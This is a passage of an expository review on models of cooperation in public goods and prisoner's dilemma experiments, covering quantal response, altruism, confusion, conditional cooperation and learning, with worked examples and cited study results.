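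Suppose a player has an alpha of 0.3 and a lambda of 0.2. The value difference is −12 + 24 × 0.3 = −4.8. Multiplying this by lambda gives −0.96, so the player contributes with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.96)), or about 0.28.

The usual derivation adds a random shock, the "error", to the utility of each action, and the player then chooses the action with the higher sum. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) sets out this derivation in general form. If the shocks follow an extreme-value distribution, the result is the logit rule. A shock can be a mistake, such as a slip in arithmetic, or a passing mood that the researcher does not observe, and the choices look the same either way.

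Lambda also depends on the units of payoff. If payoffs are measured in cents instead of tokens worth 5 cents each, the same behaviour has a lambda one fifth as large. This makes it hard to apply an estimate from one experiment to another. In *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021), a lambda of 1.05 best fit a set of two-player, two-action games, but that number means little for a game with a different currency.

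Error alone can't explain cooperation rates above 50%. For a selfish player in a social dilemma, the value difference is always negative, so p stays below 0.5 at every lambda. *Mutual cooperation and tolerance to defection in the context of socialization* (2021) notes the same limit for the prisoner's dilemma. Gächter and colleagues used eight games, and online workers who each played only one of them cooperated 61% and 64% of the time in the two games most favourable to cooperation. Selfishness with logit errors does not fit these rates.

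### Expecting other people to err

Players who know that others make errors may choose differently. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, account for this by defining a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player responds with error to the others' actual choice probabilities, which already include the others' errors. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) gives the logit version and notes that every game of this kind has at least one such equilibrium.

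Take the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Cooperating costs a selfish player 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. If the other cooperates with probability p, the average cost is 1 + p. In equilibrium both players cooperate with the same probability, which solves

p = 1/(1 + exp(lambda × (1 + p)))

With a lambda of 1, p is about 0.23. A player who was certain the other would defect would cooperate slightly more often, with probability 0.27, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by less when the other defects.

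In the public goods game with altruism, other people's choices don't affect the value difference, so the equilibrium is the logit formula. With inequity aversion they do, and there can be several equilibria. Suppose the MPCR is 0.8, everyone has an envy weight and a guilt weight of 0.8, and lambda is 0.3. Each player contributes with probability 0.96 if players expect nearly everyone to contribute, and with probability 0.003 if they expect nearly everyone to keep the tokens. Either expectation is borne out, so both outcomes are equilibria. To predict contributions, researchers therefore need to know what players expect of one another as well as the three parameters.

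### Altruism or error?

The parameters are hard to estimate because players with quite different values of alpha and lambda can have the same probability of contributing. A selfish player with an alpha of 0 and a lambda of 0.08 has a value difference of −12, and 0.08 × −12 = −0.96, so this player contributes with probability 0.28. A player with an alpha of 0.4 and a lambda of 0.4 has the same probability, as does anyone else for whom lambda × (12 − 24 × alpha) equals 0.96. We cannot distinguish these players from their choices in this game alone, however many choices we observe.

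Changing the game can. At an MPCR of 0.6, the value difference becomes −8 + 36 × alpha.

| | Alpha | Lambda | p at MPCR 0.4 | Value difference at MPCR 0.6 | p at MPCR 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately altruistic | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| Selfish and error-prone | 0 | 0.08 | 0.28 | −8 | 0.35 |

An institution that raises the return on contributions, such as a matching grant, would more than double cooperation in the first kind of population but barely change it in the second.

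The comparison works only if lambda and the distribution of errors stay the same when the game changes. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further assumptions about the errors, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any such game. A close fit to one game is therefore no evidence for the model. Testing it requires fixing the assumptions about errors in advance and then looking at how behaviour changes across games.

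### Separating the cost to oneself from the benefit to others

Raising the MPCR both lowers the cost of giving and raises the benefit to others. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, varied the two separately. Each of 32 undergraduates received 25 tokens and could keep any number of them for 5 cents each. A contributed token returned 2 or 4 cents to the contributor (the internal return) and between 2 and 12 cents to each other member of the group (the external return). Groups had two or four members. Everyone made a decision for each of ten combinations of returns and group size, without learning what others did, and a die roll picked the decision that counted for payment.

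The net cost of a contributed token was 3 cents when the internal return was 2, and 1 cent when it was 4. The last two columns show average contributions out of 25 tokens.

| Net cost per token (cents) | External return (cents) | Groups of two | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | – | 4.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 11.7 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 12 | 14.5 | – |

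The students responded to both the net cost and the external return. In groups of four with a net cost of 3 cents, raising the external return from 2 to 6 cents more than doubled contributions. When the external return was 2 cents, lowering the net cost from 3 cents to 1 had about the same effect. Selfish players who sometimes err should respond to the net cost but ignore the external return, because they never receive it for their own tokens.

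Fitting the altruism model with a logit rule over all 26 possible contributions gave an alpha of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.01. The average student would therefore give up at most 10 cents to bring someone else a dollar. The error parameter was 19 cents, so lambda was 1/19, or about 0.05 for each cent of payoff difference. With just these two parameters, the model came close to most of the ten averages. It did badly for pairs with a net cost of 1 cent and an external return of 2 cents, where it predicted about 10 tokens and the students gave 6.7.

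Error still accounts for much of the predicted contributions. Random choice would produce an average of 12.5 tokens. If alpha were zero and the error parameter stayed at 19, the formula would still predict 9.6 tokens in games with a net cost of 1 cent. An alpha of 0.10 raises this to 13.1 in groups of four with an external return of 4 cents. The estimated altruism is thus small, even though people contributed close to half of their tokens in several of the games.

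Goeree and colleagues also tested other explanations of generosity. "Warm glow", the pleasure of giving regardless of how much it helps, fitted worse than altruism and added nothing significant when combined with it. Inequity aversion also did badly. Its estimated envy weight was −0.22, which implies that people who were behind liked others to earn more, whereas the theory requires them to dislike it.

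Fixed altruism treats 6 cents for one person and 2 cents for each of three people as equally good, but the students gave 7.7 tokens in the first case and 4.9 in the second. A version in which concern for others levels off as their earnings grow captured part of this difference. It also predicted the contributions of 12 new students, some in groups of twelve, while the linear model overestimated the effect of increasing group size from four to twelve.

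Individuals varied widely around the average. Three of the 32 students never contributed anything. For the others, separate estimates of alpha ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, although only one of the negative values was statistically significant.

Inequity aversion explains contributions better when people can respond to what a partner gives. *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems* (Gavassa Pérez, 2022) measured each participant's preferences in separate bargaining and giving games, then compared the contributions those preferences implied with how much the participant chose to give for each possible contribution by a partner. With an MPCR of 0.6, the most successful explanations were inequity aversion, concern for whoever earns least, and a wish to avoid actions the participant considered blameworthy. A concern for total payoffs did not predict these choices. The students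 in the Goeree study chose without knowing what anyone else would do, so a dislike of being behind had much less scope to affect their choices. This makes the contradiction between the two results less sharp than it may seem.

### When people face only one version of the game

Seeing all the returns side by side may have exaggerated the students' responses in the ten-treatment experiment, as seeing eight games in a row may have done in the study by Gächter and colleagues. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, removed the comparison. In their main study, 716 people in Britain and Austria each made a single decision in a group of four, with an MPCR of either 0.4 or 0.8. Contributions averaged 40% to 50% of the endowment at both values. Doubling the MPCR with the same endowment changed contributions by −0.7 percentage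 points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0). Doubling it while halving the endowment, which held the gains from full cooperation constant, changed them by 4.7 points (−0.9 to 10.3).

This is a problem for attempts to identify altruism by raising the MPCR. Suppose that people face an all-or-nothing choice and 45% contribute at an MPCR of 0.4. If alpha is 0.3, the logit model predicts that 61% will contribute at 0.8, a larger increase than either confidence interval allows. If alpha is 0, it predicts 48%, which is consistent with the data. But the model with alpha at 0 fits only because lambda is so low that people choose almost at random. The participants did not choose this way, since their contributions were far from evenly spread and those who expected more from others gave more. Their expectations hardly changed with the MPCR, which may be why their contributions hardly changed either.

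In prisoner's dilemmas, by contrast, Gächter and colleagues found that a larger gain from mutual cooperation modestly increased cooperation even when each person played only one game. Struwe and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of game may work differently when people make a single decision.

### None, half or all

People also favour certain amounts. Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, gave 308 online workers 10 cents each and let them transfer any part of it to a partner. The experimenters multiplied the transfer by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, and each worker made one decision with one multiplier. Anyone who failed a comprehension question could not take part. Across all multipliers, 22.4% of workers transferred nothing, 19.2% half, 52.3% everything and 6.2% some other amount.

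A logit model with altruism cannot produce this pattern. Each extra cent transferred changes the player's utility by the same amount, so the probability either rises steadily or falls steadily across the whole scale. If the model gives a probability of 52% to transferring all 10 cents, it must give about 25% to transferring 9 cents, 1% to half and almost nothing to zero. Mixing altruistic and selfish people would add a peak at zero but not in the middle.

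As the multiplier rose, fewer people gave nothing and more gave everything, but the share who gave half did not change significantly. When asked why, 24% of those who gave half mentioned fairness, although splitting the money equally does not generally lead to equal earnings when the experimenter multiplies transfers. Another 15% expected the partner to give half, and 22% were unsure what the partner would do.

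Choices also cluster at round numbers in the ten-treatment experiment. Of its 320 choices, 186 (58%) are multiples of five, compared with the 23% expected from random choice. A model that smooths out these clusters may still predict the average well, but it will misjudge how many people give nothing, and an institution that punishes anyone below a fixed contribution depends on that number.

One remedy is to model some people as following a fixed rule, such as giving half, and the rest as following the logit rule. The single-decision data are not enough to determine exactly how to divide people between the two. Capraro and colleagues point out that the shift from giving nothing to giving everything could occur because each person has a personal threshold or because each person gradually becomes more likely to cooperate. Struwe and colleagues, whose participants could give any whole number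 from 0 up to 50 or 100, found that contributions were spread much more widely than fixed rules of giving none, half or all would imply.

### Asking what the group should do

In all of these models, each player asks "What should I do?" In team reasoning, which the economist Michael Bacharach developed, a player may instead ask "What should we do?", work out the best plan for the group and do their part. *Choosing to Cooperate* (2020) stresses that this differs from adding altruism to the payoffs. The player still maximises utility, but for the group rather than for themselves.

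The difference shows in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 35, R = 30, P = 25 and S = 5. Together the players earn 60 if both cooperate, 50 if both defect and 40 if only one cooperates. Two individuals who each wanted to maximise the joint payoff could still get stuck at mutual defection, because either one would lower the total by switching alone. A pair who reason as a team compare 60 with 50 and cooperate.

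The cooperation probability is then the chance that a person sees the situation as a decision for the group, rather than the result of a noisy comparison of values. In the four-player public goods game, each contribution raises the group's total by 12 tokens whatever the others do, so anyone who thinks as a group member contributes. If 28% of people think that way, 28% contribute. If the MPCR doesn't affect how people see the situation, the figure stays at 28% when the MPCR rises. This prediction fits the single-decision experiment better than the logit model with altruism does, but it doesn't fit the students who responded to each change in the returns.

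Theorists disagree about what a team member should do when partners may not think as a team. In Robert Sugden's version, team members need assurance that everyone will cooperate. In Bacharach's "circumspect" version, they can cooperate without that assurance, at the risk of being exploited. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that each player thinks as a team member with probability omega and otherwise defects. If team members cooperate, the expected joint payoff is 50 − 20 × omega + 30 × omega², which exceeds the 50 from mutual defection only if omega is above two thirds. Below that, the team does best if its own members defect too.

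*Choosing to Cooperate* simulates team reasoning. Each agent has a probability of cooperating and adjusts it after seeing what the rest of the team did. Cooperation stays high under a wide range of conditions, and cooperators lose out badly only if they adapt very slowly. However, the simulation explores the theory, and its probabilities are not fitted to people's choices. Until researchers separately measure how people see the situation, they can make team reasoning match almost any cooperation rate by assuming the right share of team thinkers.

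### Is the generosity only confusion?

Some researchers argue that much apparent generosity comes from misunderstanding the game. Because the selfish choice in the standard game is to give nothing, a selfish player who misjudges the payoffs can only err by giving something. If a model leaves out such errors, its estimate of altruism will include them.

*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) had people play with computers, which offers a way to separate alpha from lambda. No person benefits from a contribution to a computer group, so alpha drops out of the value difference and lambda can be estimated on its own. If 28% of people contributed in the four-player game, whether they played with computers or with people, the estimates would be an alpha of 0 and a lambda of 0.08. If 28% contributed with people but only 8% with computers, the estimates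 would be an alpha of 0.3 and a lambda of 0.2. The method assumes that people treat the computers as machines and err equally often with both kinds of partner.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West found in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016) that people playing with computers divided into the same behavioural types as people playing with other people. Some matched the computers' contributions, although doing so benefited nobody. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (2022), most participants misjudged the payoffs when they played with computers, and more than half said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves.

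Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained participants more thoroughly and still found that they contributed more when playing with people than with computers. By their own test, no more than 4% misunderstood the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74% of the trained participants in the second of the two experiments wrongly answered a question from an earlier study. They had to say whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a single round depends on what the others give. It doesn't, but someone who imagines that others will see and respond to their contribution might think so. Wang and colleagues replied that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

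Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, raised two further problems. The experiments had no comparison group with ordinary training, so they could not show that the extra training had reduced confusion. People also still gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues attributed this to social norms, but habit or misunderstanding could explain it too. Fosgaard and Wengström stressed that some people do not realise that keeping everything earns them the most, while others do not realise that full contribution is best for the group. A well-meaning person who makes the second mistake could give too little.

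If confusion about the best strategy caused most contributions, explaining that strategy should reduce them. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some participants which choices maximise individual income and which maximise group income. They found no significant effect on contributions or on what participants expected from others. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), an experiment that restricted what players knew about the game, also concluded that confusion does not necessarily inflate cooperation, and that cooperation and its decline do not result purely from confusion and learning.

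People contribute more with human partners than with computers, which is the best evidence that they care about others or about how they treat them. Their persistent giving to computers is the best evidence that some contributions have another source. How much each accounts for is unsettled and probably varies with the instructions. An alpha estimated only from games between people is therefore likely to be too high unless the model allows for misunderstanding. Letting lambda absorb all the misunderstanding would also mislead, because it would treat as random an error that the same person may repeat in every round, or suddenly stop making once the payoffs become clear.

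## How people respond to others, and why contributions decline

When people play a public goods game repeatedly, they see what the others gave, and most are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do or when they expect others to. A group of conditional cooperators can start out generous and end up giving little without anyone becoming more selfish. Researchers disagree about how much of the usual decline in contributions this explains. Some of the decline may come from people learning that contributing costs them money, or from people becoming less willing to match others.

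### Measuring conditional cooperation

If a player's contributions fall together with the group's, the player may be following the others or may have stopped contributing for an unrelated reason. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) avoided this ambiguity by asking participants in advance how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, a technique economists call the strategy method.

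Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021) used this method with 388 students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey for *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The students played the four-player game with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table with the amount they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens.

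The experimenters picked one member of each group at random. The other three gave the ordinary amounts they had chosen, and the picked member gave the amount listed in the table for the average of those three contributions. Any entry in the table could therefore cost real money. The students played this game only once, so they had nothing to gain from building a reputation.

A free rider enters zero in every row of the table. A conditional cooperator's entries rise with the others' average contribution. "Triangle" contributors give more as the others give more, up to a point, and then give less. In the original 2001 experiment, about half of participants were conditional cooperators and about 30% were free riders.

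Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants and reclassified everyone by the same rules. They classified 61.3% as conditional cooperators, 19.2% as free riders and 10.4% as triangle contributors. Very few people gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did. This is evidence against models of simple altruism, in which what a person gives doesn't depend on what others contribute.

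The label "conditional cooperator" covers both someone who gives one token for every three that the others give and someone who matches them exactly. Only 28 of the 360 students in the main analysis by Weber and colleagues matched exactly. A simulation therefore needs to include how steeply a person's contributions rise with those of others, as well as the person's type. *The determinants of trust*, which draws on representative samples from six OECD countries, uses this slope as its measure of conditional cooperation.

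In the Weber study, the share of conditional cooperators did not differ significantly between the four countries, but the slope of students' responses to others' contributions did. For each extra token that the others gave, the average student gave 0.44 more in the United States and Britain and 0.29 more in Morocco and Turkey. These averages include free riders and triangle contributors. Ordinary contributions averaged 7.1 tokens in the United States, 7.9 in Britain, 4.6 in Morocco and 5.7 in Turkey.

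Weber and colleagues attribute most of this gap to expectations, because students in the two Western countries expected others to give more. That explanation fits Morocco better than Turkey, where students expected about as much from others as the American and British students did but gave less.

### From an expectation to a contribution

The table alone doesn't predict what someone will give, because in the ordinary game players choose without knowing what the others will give. Weber and colleagues therefore also asked students to guess the others' average contribution and paid them for accurate guesses. If a student expects an average of 10 and entered 7 in the row for 10, the predicted contribution is 7.

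These predictions only partly explained what students contributed. In the United States and Britain, a prediction one token higher went with an actual contribution 0.50 tokens higher. Expecting one token more from the others went with a contribution 0.30 tokens higher, even when the prediction from the table was the same. Fischbacher and Gächter had found the same pattern. One possible reason is that people follow others more closely than their tables imply. Another is that some students gave a guess that justified their choice, since they stated their expectations after choosing a contribution.

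In a repeated game, expectations change with experience. A simple rule moves the old expectation part of the way towards what the player has just seen:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (observed average − old expectation)

With a learning rate of 0.5, a player who expected 12 tokens and saw 8 will expect 10 in the next round. With a rate of 0, the expectation never changes, and with a rate of 1, the player expects the same number they saw in the last round.

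Park, Sestito and colleagues (2019), in *Neural computations underlying strategic social decision-making in groups*, fitted a more elaborate version of this rule to the choices of 25 people who played a threshold game in a brain scanner, and estimated an average learning rate of 0.51. Each person played 12 games of 15 rounds in a group of five. The group received a reward only if at least two members (in some games) or four (in others) contributed.

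The best-fitting model combined these changing expectations with the player's immediate reward and the rewards the group could still earn in later rounds. It did better than models that included only one of these rewards. However, participants didn't know that a computer generated the other members' choices. In a threshold game, contributing can also benefit the contributor, so people may learn at a different rate in a linear public goods game.

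### How imperfect matching lowers the average

Suppose four players each have 20 tokens and expect the others to give 12 each. Everyone gives 90% of what they expect, and their learning rate is 0.5, so after each round their expectation moves halfway toward what the others gave. In the first round everyone gives 10.8 tokens. Expectations then fall to 11.4, so in the second round everyone gives about 10.3. Expectations and contributions keep falling by 5% a round.

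In another group, three players contribute exactly what they expect others to contribute, and the fourth is a free rider. Each of the three sees two others contribute as much as they did and one contribute nothing, so the others' average is two thirds of their own contribution. The table shows both groups.

| Round | Four players who match 90%: expectation | Average contribution | Three exact matchers and a free rider: matchers' expectation | Average contribution |
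|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

In the first group, contributions fall from 54% of the endowment to 34%, or 2.2 percentage points a round, although nobody free rides or changes how they respond to others. Burton-Chellew and West's *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* reports an average decline of 2.4 points a round across 237 published games. The similarity is not evidence for the explanation, because a different matching percentage or learning rate would produce a different decline.

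If all four players exactly match what they expect others to give, the average contribution stays where it started, even if two initially expect 8 tokens and the other two expect 16, as long as they all learn at the same rate. Contributions decline in this model when players give less than they expect others to give, or when some players free ride.

Contributions don't have to fall to zero. If each player gives 2 tokens plus 70% of what they expect others to give, contributions start at 10.4 tokens and level off at about 6.7. Real contributions rarely disappear, so a simulation in which people give only a fixed percentage of what they expect will eventually exaggerate the decline.

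One way to test this explanation is to group cooperative people together. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, cite experiments in which cooperation stayed high when non-selfish players interacted only with one another. If the members of such groups matched each other's contributions closely, imperfect matching would do little to lower contributions. The result is harder to explain if contributions fall only because people learn that giving is costly, since giving costs just as much in a cooperative group. However, sorting people by how much they give could also group together those who are slow to learn this.

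### Learning that contributing does not pay

A player who misunderstands the payoffs at first may discover by trial and error that giving less brings in more money. In the four-player game each contributed token costs the giver 0.6 tokens on balance, but this is hard to see, because the player's earnings also rise and fall with the others' contributions. Burton-Chellew and West measure how much of the possible range of earnings a player controls:

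influence = (1 − MPCR)/[(1 − MPCR) + MPCR × (n − 1)]

In the four-player game this is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third. Influence is larger in small groups and when the MPCR is low, so learning from payoffs should be faster in those cases.

To isolate this kind of learning, they had people put virtual money into a "black box" for 16 rounds. Participants saw what they earned but knew neither the payoff formula nor that other people were involved, so concern for others cannot have played a part. In groups of three with an MPCR of 0.4, where influence is 43%, contributions fell from 46% to 15%. Influence is only 11% or 12% in groups of twelve with the same MPCR and at an MPCR of 0.8, and contributions in these cases ended just above 50%.

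People can sometimes learn even when their own contributions have little effect on their earnings. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports other experiments of this kind, in which people learned to earn more even in groups of twelve and at an MPCR of 0.8. They also learned when their partners were computers that chose at random.

Contributions in the 237 published games declined faster in smaller groups and at lower MPCRs, as payoff-based learning predicts. Burton-Chellew and West also looked at ten games with an MPCR above 1, in which giving everything is best for both the player and the group. Players began by giving only 66% on average. Neither selfishness nor altruism explains why someone who understood such a game would give less than everything, though spite could.

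The effect of the MPCR is weaker evidence than it may seem, because social preferences can also produce it. When the MPCR is higher, people lose less money by matching others' contributions. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, for example, less guilt is then enough to make someone match full contributors, so more people should be willing to keep contributing. The effect of group size has no such obvious explanation.

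Burton-Chellew and Guérin ran a more direct test with 616 people in Lausanne, who played nine rounds in fixed groups of four with an MPCR of 0.4. The experimenters varied what each group saw after every round. The last column gives the share of groups whose contributions had a statistically significant downward trend.

| Shown after each round | Groups | Decline per round (percentage points) | Groups with a downward trend |
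|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | About 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | About 3.4 | 65% |

Showing players their earnings as well as the others' contributions nearly doubled the rate of decline, even though players who understand the game can calculate their earnings from those contributions. Imperfect matching alone cannot explain the faster decline. Contributions to computer partners also fell, from 41% before the nine rounds to between 27% and 35% afterwards, although players had no reason to revise their expectations of computers that chose at random.

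The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether people respond to others. Contributions fell faster, by 0.9 points a round, when players saw what others gave than when they saw nothing. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 points faster to 0.5 points slower, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. Showing people their earnings may also have drawn their attention to money instead of correcting a mistake.

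Other experiments suggest that learning about payoffs isn't the whole explanation. In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, players with limited information did not produce the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, telling people which choices earn the most had no significant effect on their contribution tables or on what they gave.

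Researchers also disagree about how far the types reflect confusion. Wang and colleagues found that the mix of types differed between people playing with humans and people playing with computers, which suggests that the tables measure more than confusion. In their second experiment, they found no significant link between type and understanding, but Strømland and colleagues objected that 72 participants were too few to detect one. Strømland and colleagues cited an earlier study of 2,042 people in which about 40% misjudged the most profitable contribution, and those people had a different mix of types from the rest.

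### When the willingness to match changes

Fischbacher and Gächter explained the decline by assuming that each person's contribution table stays the same while expectations change. Each of their participants filled in the table once, either before or after ten rounds of play, and the distribution of types was similar in both groups. Andreozzi and colleagues asked people to fill it in before every round, which showed whether individuals changed.

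In the experiment, 134 students in Trento played a two-player game. Each player had 100 tokens and could transfer 0, 50 or 100 of them to the other player, and the experimenters tripled each transfer. One player moved first and the other responded. Before learning their role, all players stated how much they would transfer as first mover and how much they would transfer in response to each of the three possible transfers. They played ten rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each time.

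About two thirds of the students began as conditional cooperators. Andreozzi and colleagues called a student stable if their first-round type was also their most common type in the last five rounds. By this measure, 77% of the initially selfish students were stable, compared with 48% of the initial imperfect matchers and 30% of the initial exact matchers. Many exact matchers ended up giving nothing in response to any transfer, but hardly anyone moved in the opposite direction.

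Expectations explained part of this change. The students guessed what their partners would do, and those who expected others to return a high transfer were more likely to be conditional cooperators. The odds that a student would choose a conditionally cooperative strategy fell by about 21% each round, or by about 16% after controlling for these guesses. A simulation in which only expectations change would therefore miss most of the decline.

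The cause of the rest of the decline is less clear. Conditional cooperators may have stopped reciprocating once they realised that others would not. To test this, the experimenters showed about half of the students, whenever they moved first, how their partner would have responded to each possible transfer. This made no significant difference to the decline, which favours the explanation that people learned what was profitable for themselves.

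Players may also have been acting strategically. A session had only about 22 players, so someone might cooperate early in case they met the same partner again, then stop as the end approached. People may also have reconsidered because they were asked for a full strategy ten times, each time after seeing their previous payoff. The result therefore does not show that people would change as much in an ordinary public goods game.

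It does undermine the common practice of looking for confusion among people whose tables follow no clear pattern. In Trento, the students most likely to change had started as exact matchers, whose answers looked sensible.

### Inferring intentions from repeated play

In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) tried to infer changes in motivation directly from people's contributions. They analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in games of 7, 10, 20 and 30 rounds.

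They first grouped people whose contributions followed similar paths, even if the changes came at different times. For example, two players who suddenly stop contributing, one in round 3 and the other in round 7, count as similar, although a round-by-round comparison would separate them.

They then fitted a model in which each player has two possible intentions, one cooperative and one selfish. An intention here assigns a value to each possible contribution, and that value can depend on what the others have been giving. The algorithm estimates the values that would make the players' observed choices most likely, and the chance that a player switches from one intention to the other between rounds.

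In the ten-round games, this produced six groups. Some people gave almost nothing throughout, and others kept contributing, sometimes even when their partners gave little. People in another group started near full contributions and then stopped abruptly, at almost any point in the game. The average can therefore decline smoothly even when many individuals change suddenly.

The most novel group is the "Switchers", who moved back and forth between giving and withholding. They made up 21.4% of all participants, but their share varied with the length of the game.

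| Rounds in the game | Share of Switchers |
|---|---|
| 7 | 41% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 30 | 0% |

Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people experiment at first and settle on a strategy when they have more time. But the games of different lengths come from different experiments, and some of the 20-round games included interventions such as punishment or chat. Following the same people through a long game would be a better test.

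Deliberate switching is also hard to distinguish from random choice. Someone who tosses a coin each round changes their choice half the time. The Switchers changed intention with a probability of 39% to 48% and, like coin-flippers, showed almost no correlation from one round to the next. They also responded less to others' contributions than the remaining participants did (a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41).

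Hausladen and colleagues advise patience when someone stops contributing, because a Switcher will often start again. This advice would be just as good if the person were choosing at random. A fine, however, might persuade someone who is weighing two strategies but would have little effect on someone who chooses at random.

The groups also overlap. They account for only 29.5% of the variation between people's paths, and 27% of participants in the ten-round games were closer to another group than to their own. A simulation that gave every member of a group the same behaviour would leave out most of the differences between people.

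### Norms, expectations and payoffs in Spain and China

People may contribute because they think it is right, because they think others approve of it, or because they expect others to do it. Contribution tables do not separate these reasons. A model that Gavrilets proposed in 2021 does, by treating a choice as a weighted combination of several influences:

choice = a × most profitable choice + b × personal norm + c × perceived norm of others + d × expected choice of others

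The personal norm is what the player thinks is right, and the perceived norm is what the player thinks others consider right. If someone in authority recommends a choice, the model adds a term for that too. After each round, beliefs move towards what the player did and saw others do.

Suppose the most profitable choice is to take 24 points from a shared resource, and a player thinks it right to take 14, believes that others approve of taking 18, and expects them to take 22. If the weights are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, the player takes 18.6 points. (These weights are only an illustration.)

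Researchers estimated the model using a common-pool game in Spain in 2020 and repeated the experiment in China in 2022. Each country had two treatments with about 150 participants, who played one round a day for 35 days in groups of six that changed daily. Each participant had 30 points a day. If all players were purely selfish, each would put 24 of these into extracting the resource, but 14 would be best for the group. In one treatment, a daily message told participants this.

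Average extraction started above 14 and rose over time but stayed below 24. In both countries, personal norms and the expected choices of others had larger weights than profit and the perceived norms of others. All four weights were statistically different from zero.

Chinese participants extracted more than Spanish participants, and the estimates suggest that stronger conformity was the reason. Chinese participants' beliefs about what others approved of more closely followed what they saw others do. Greed does not seem to explain the difference, because without the message, profit had a significantly smaller weight in China than in Spain.

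The message reduced extraction in China but did not change average extraction in Spain. Spanish participants who had scored as prosocial or as rule-followers in separate tests took less after seeing it, while individualists and rule-breakers took more. A model of the average Spanish participant would hide these opposite responses.

The researchers also applied the model to two Spanish collective-risk experiments from 2018 and 2020, which lasted 28 days. If a group of six contributed less than 300 of its 600 points in a day, its members faced a 60% or 90% risk of losing that day's earnings. Personal norms had a larger weight here than in the common-pool game, perhaps because an equal share of 50 points was an obvious standard. Weights estimated in one game may therefore be wrong for another.

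These weights do not prove what caused people's choices. The most profitable choice depends on what a player expects others to do, so the influence of profit is difficult to separate from that of expectations. Asking people every day what they think is right could also make them more likely to act on it. In the collective-risk game, at least, stating beliefs before rather than after choosing made no significant difference.

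### How stable a person's type is

Simulations often draw agents from measured shares of types and keep each agent's type fixed. The shares are fairly stable, but individuals' types are less so. Andreozzi and colleagues describe an experiment by Muller and others in which the shares changed little over five rounds, although almost two thirds of participants changed type at least once. In another experiment, by Volk and others, people filled in the table three times over five months, and the shares again changed little, but nearly half of the participants changed type at least once.

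If people drew a new type at random each time, in the proportions found in Thöni and Volk's combined data, about 76% would change type at least once over three measurements. The observed figure is nearly 50%, so a person's type helps predict their later behaviour, but it is a poor guide to what any one person will do months later.

Types inferred from actual play can also depend on the rules. Hausladen and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Fallucci in which 58% of players who kept the same partners were reciprocators and 9% were purely self-interested. When partners changed at random, the figures were 25% and 52%. A selfish player has a reason to reciprocate when partners stay the same, so some of the reciprocators with fixed partners might stop reciprocating if a new institution moved people between groups.

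Personality tests do not fully solve the problem. In Spain, people who followed rules in one test had about five times the odds of scoring as prosocial in another, but in China the two results were unrelated. Prosocial and individualist participants also behaved similarly in the common-pool game until the message appeared.

Assuming that each person has a fixed type may be good enough to predict average contributions over a few rounds under familiar rules. It is riskier for an institution that expels low contributors or groups cooperative people together, because its success depends on the same individuals continuing to behave as before. A simulation can instead give agents a chance of changing type each round, with exact matchers more likely to become free riders than the reverse. It can also replace fixed types with a learning rule such as experience-weighted attraction, in which the appeal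 of contributing changes with the payoffs a player receives or could have received.

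## Predicting play in repeated prisoner's dilemmas that the model has not seen

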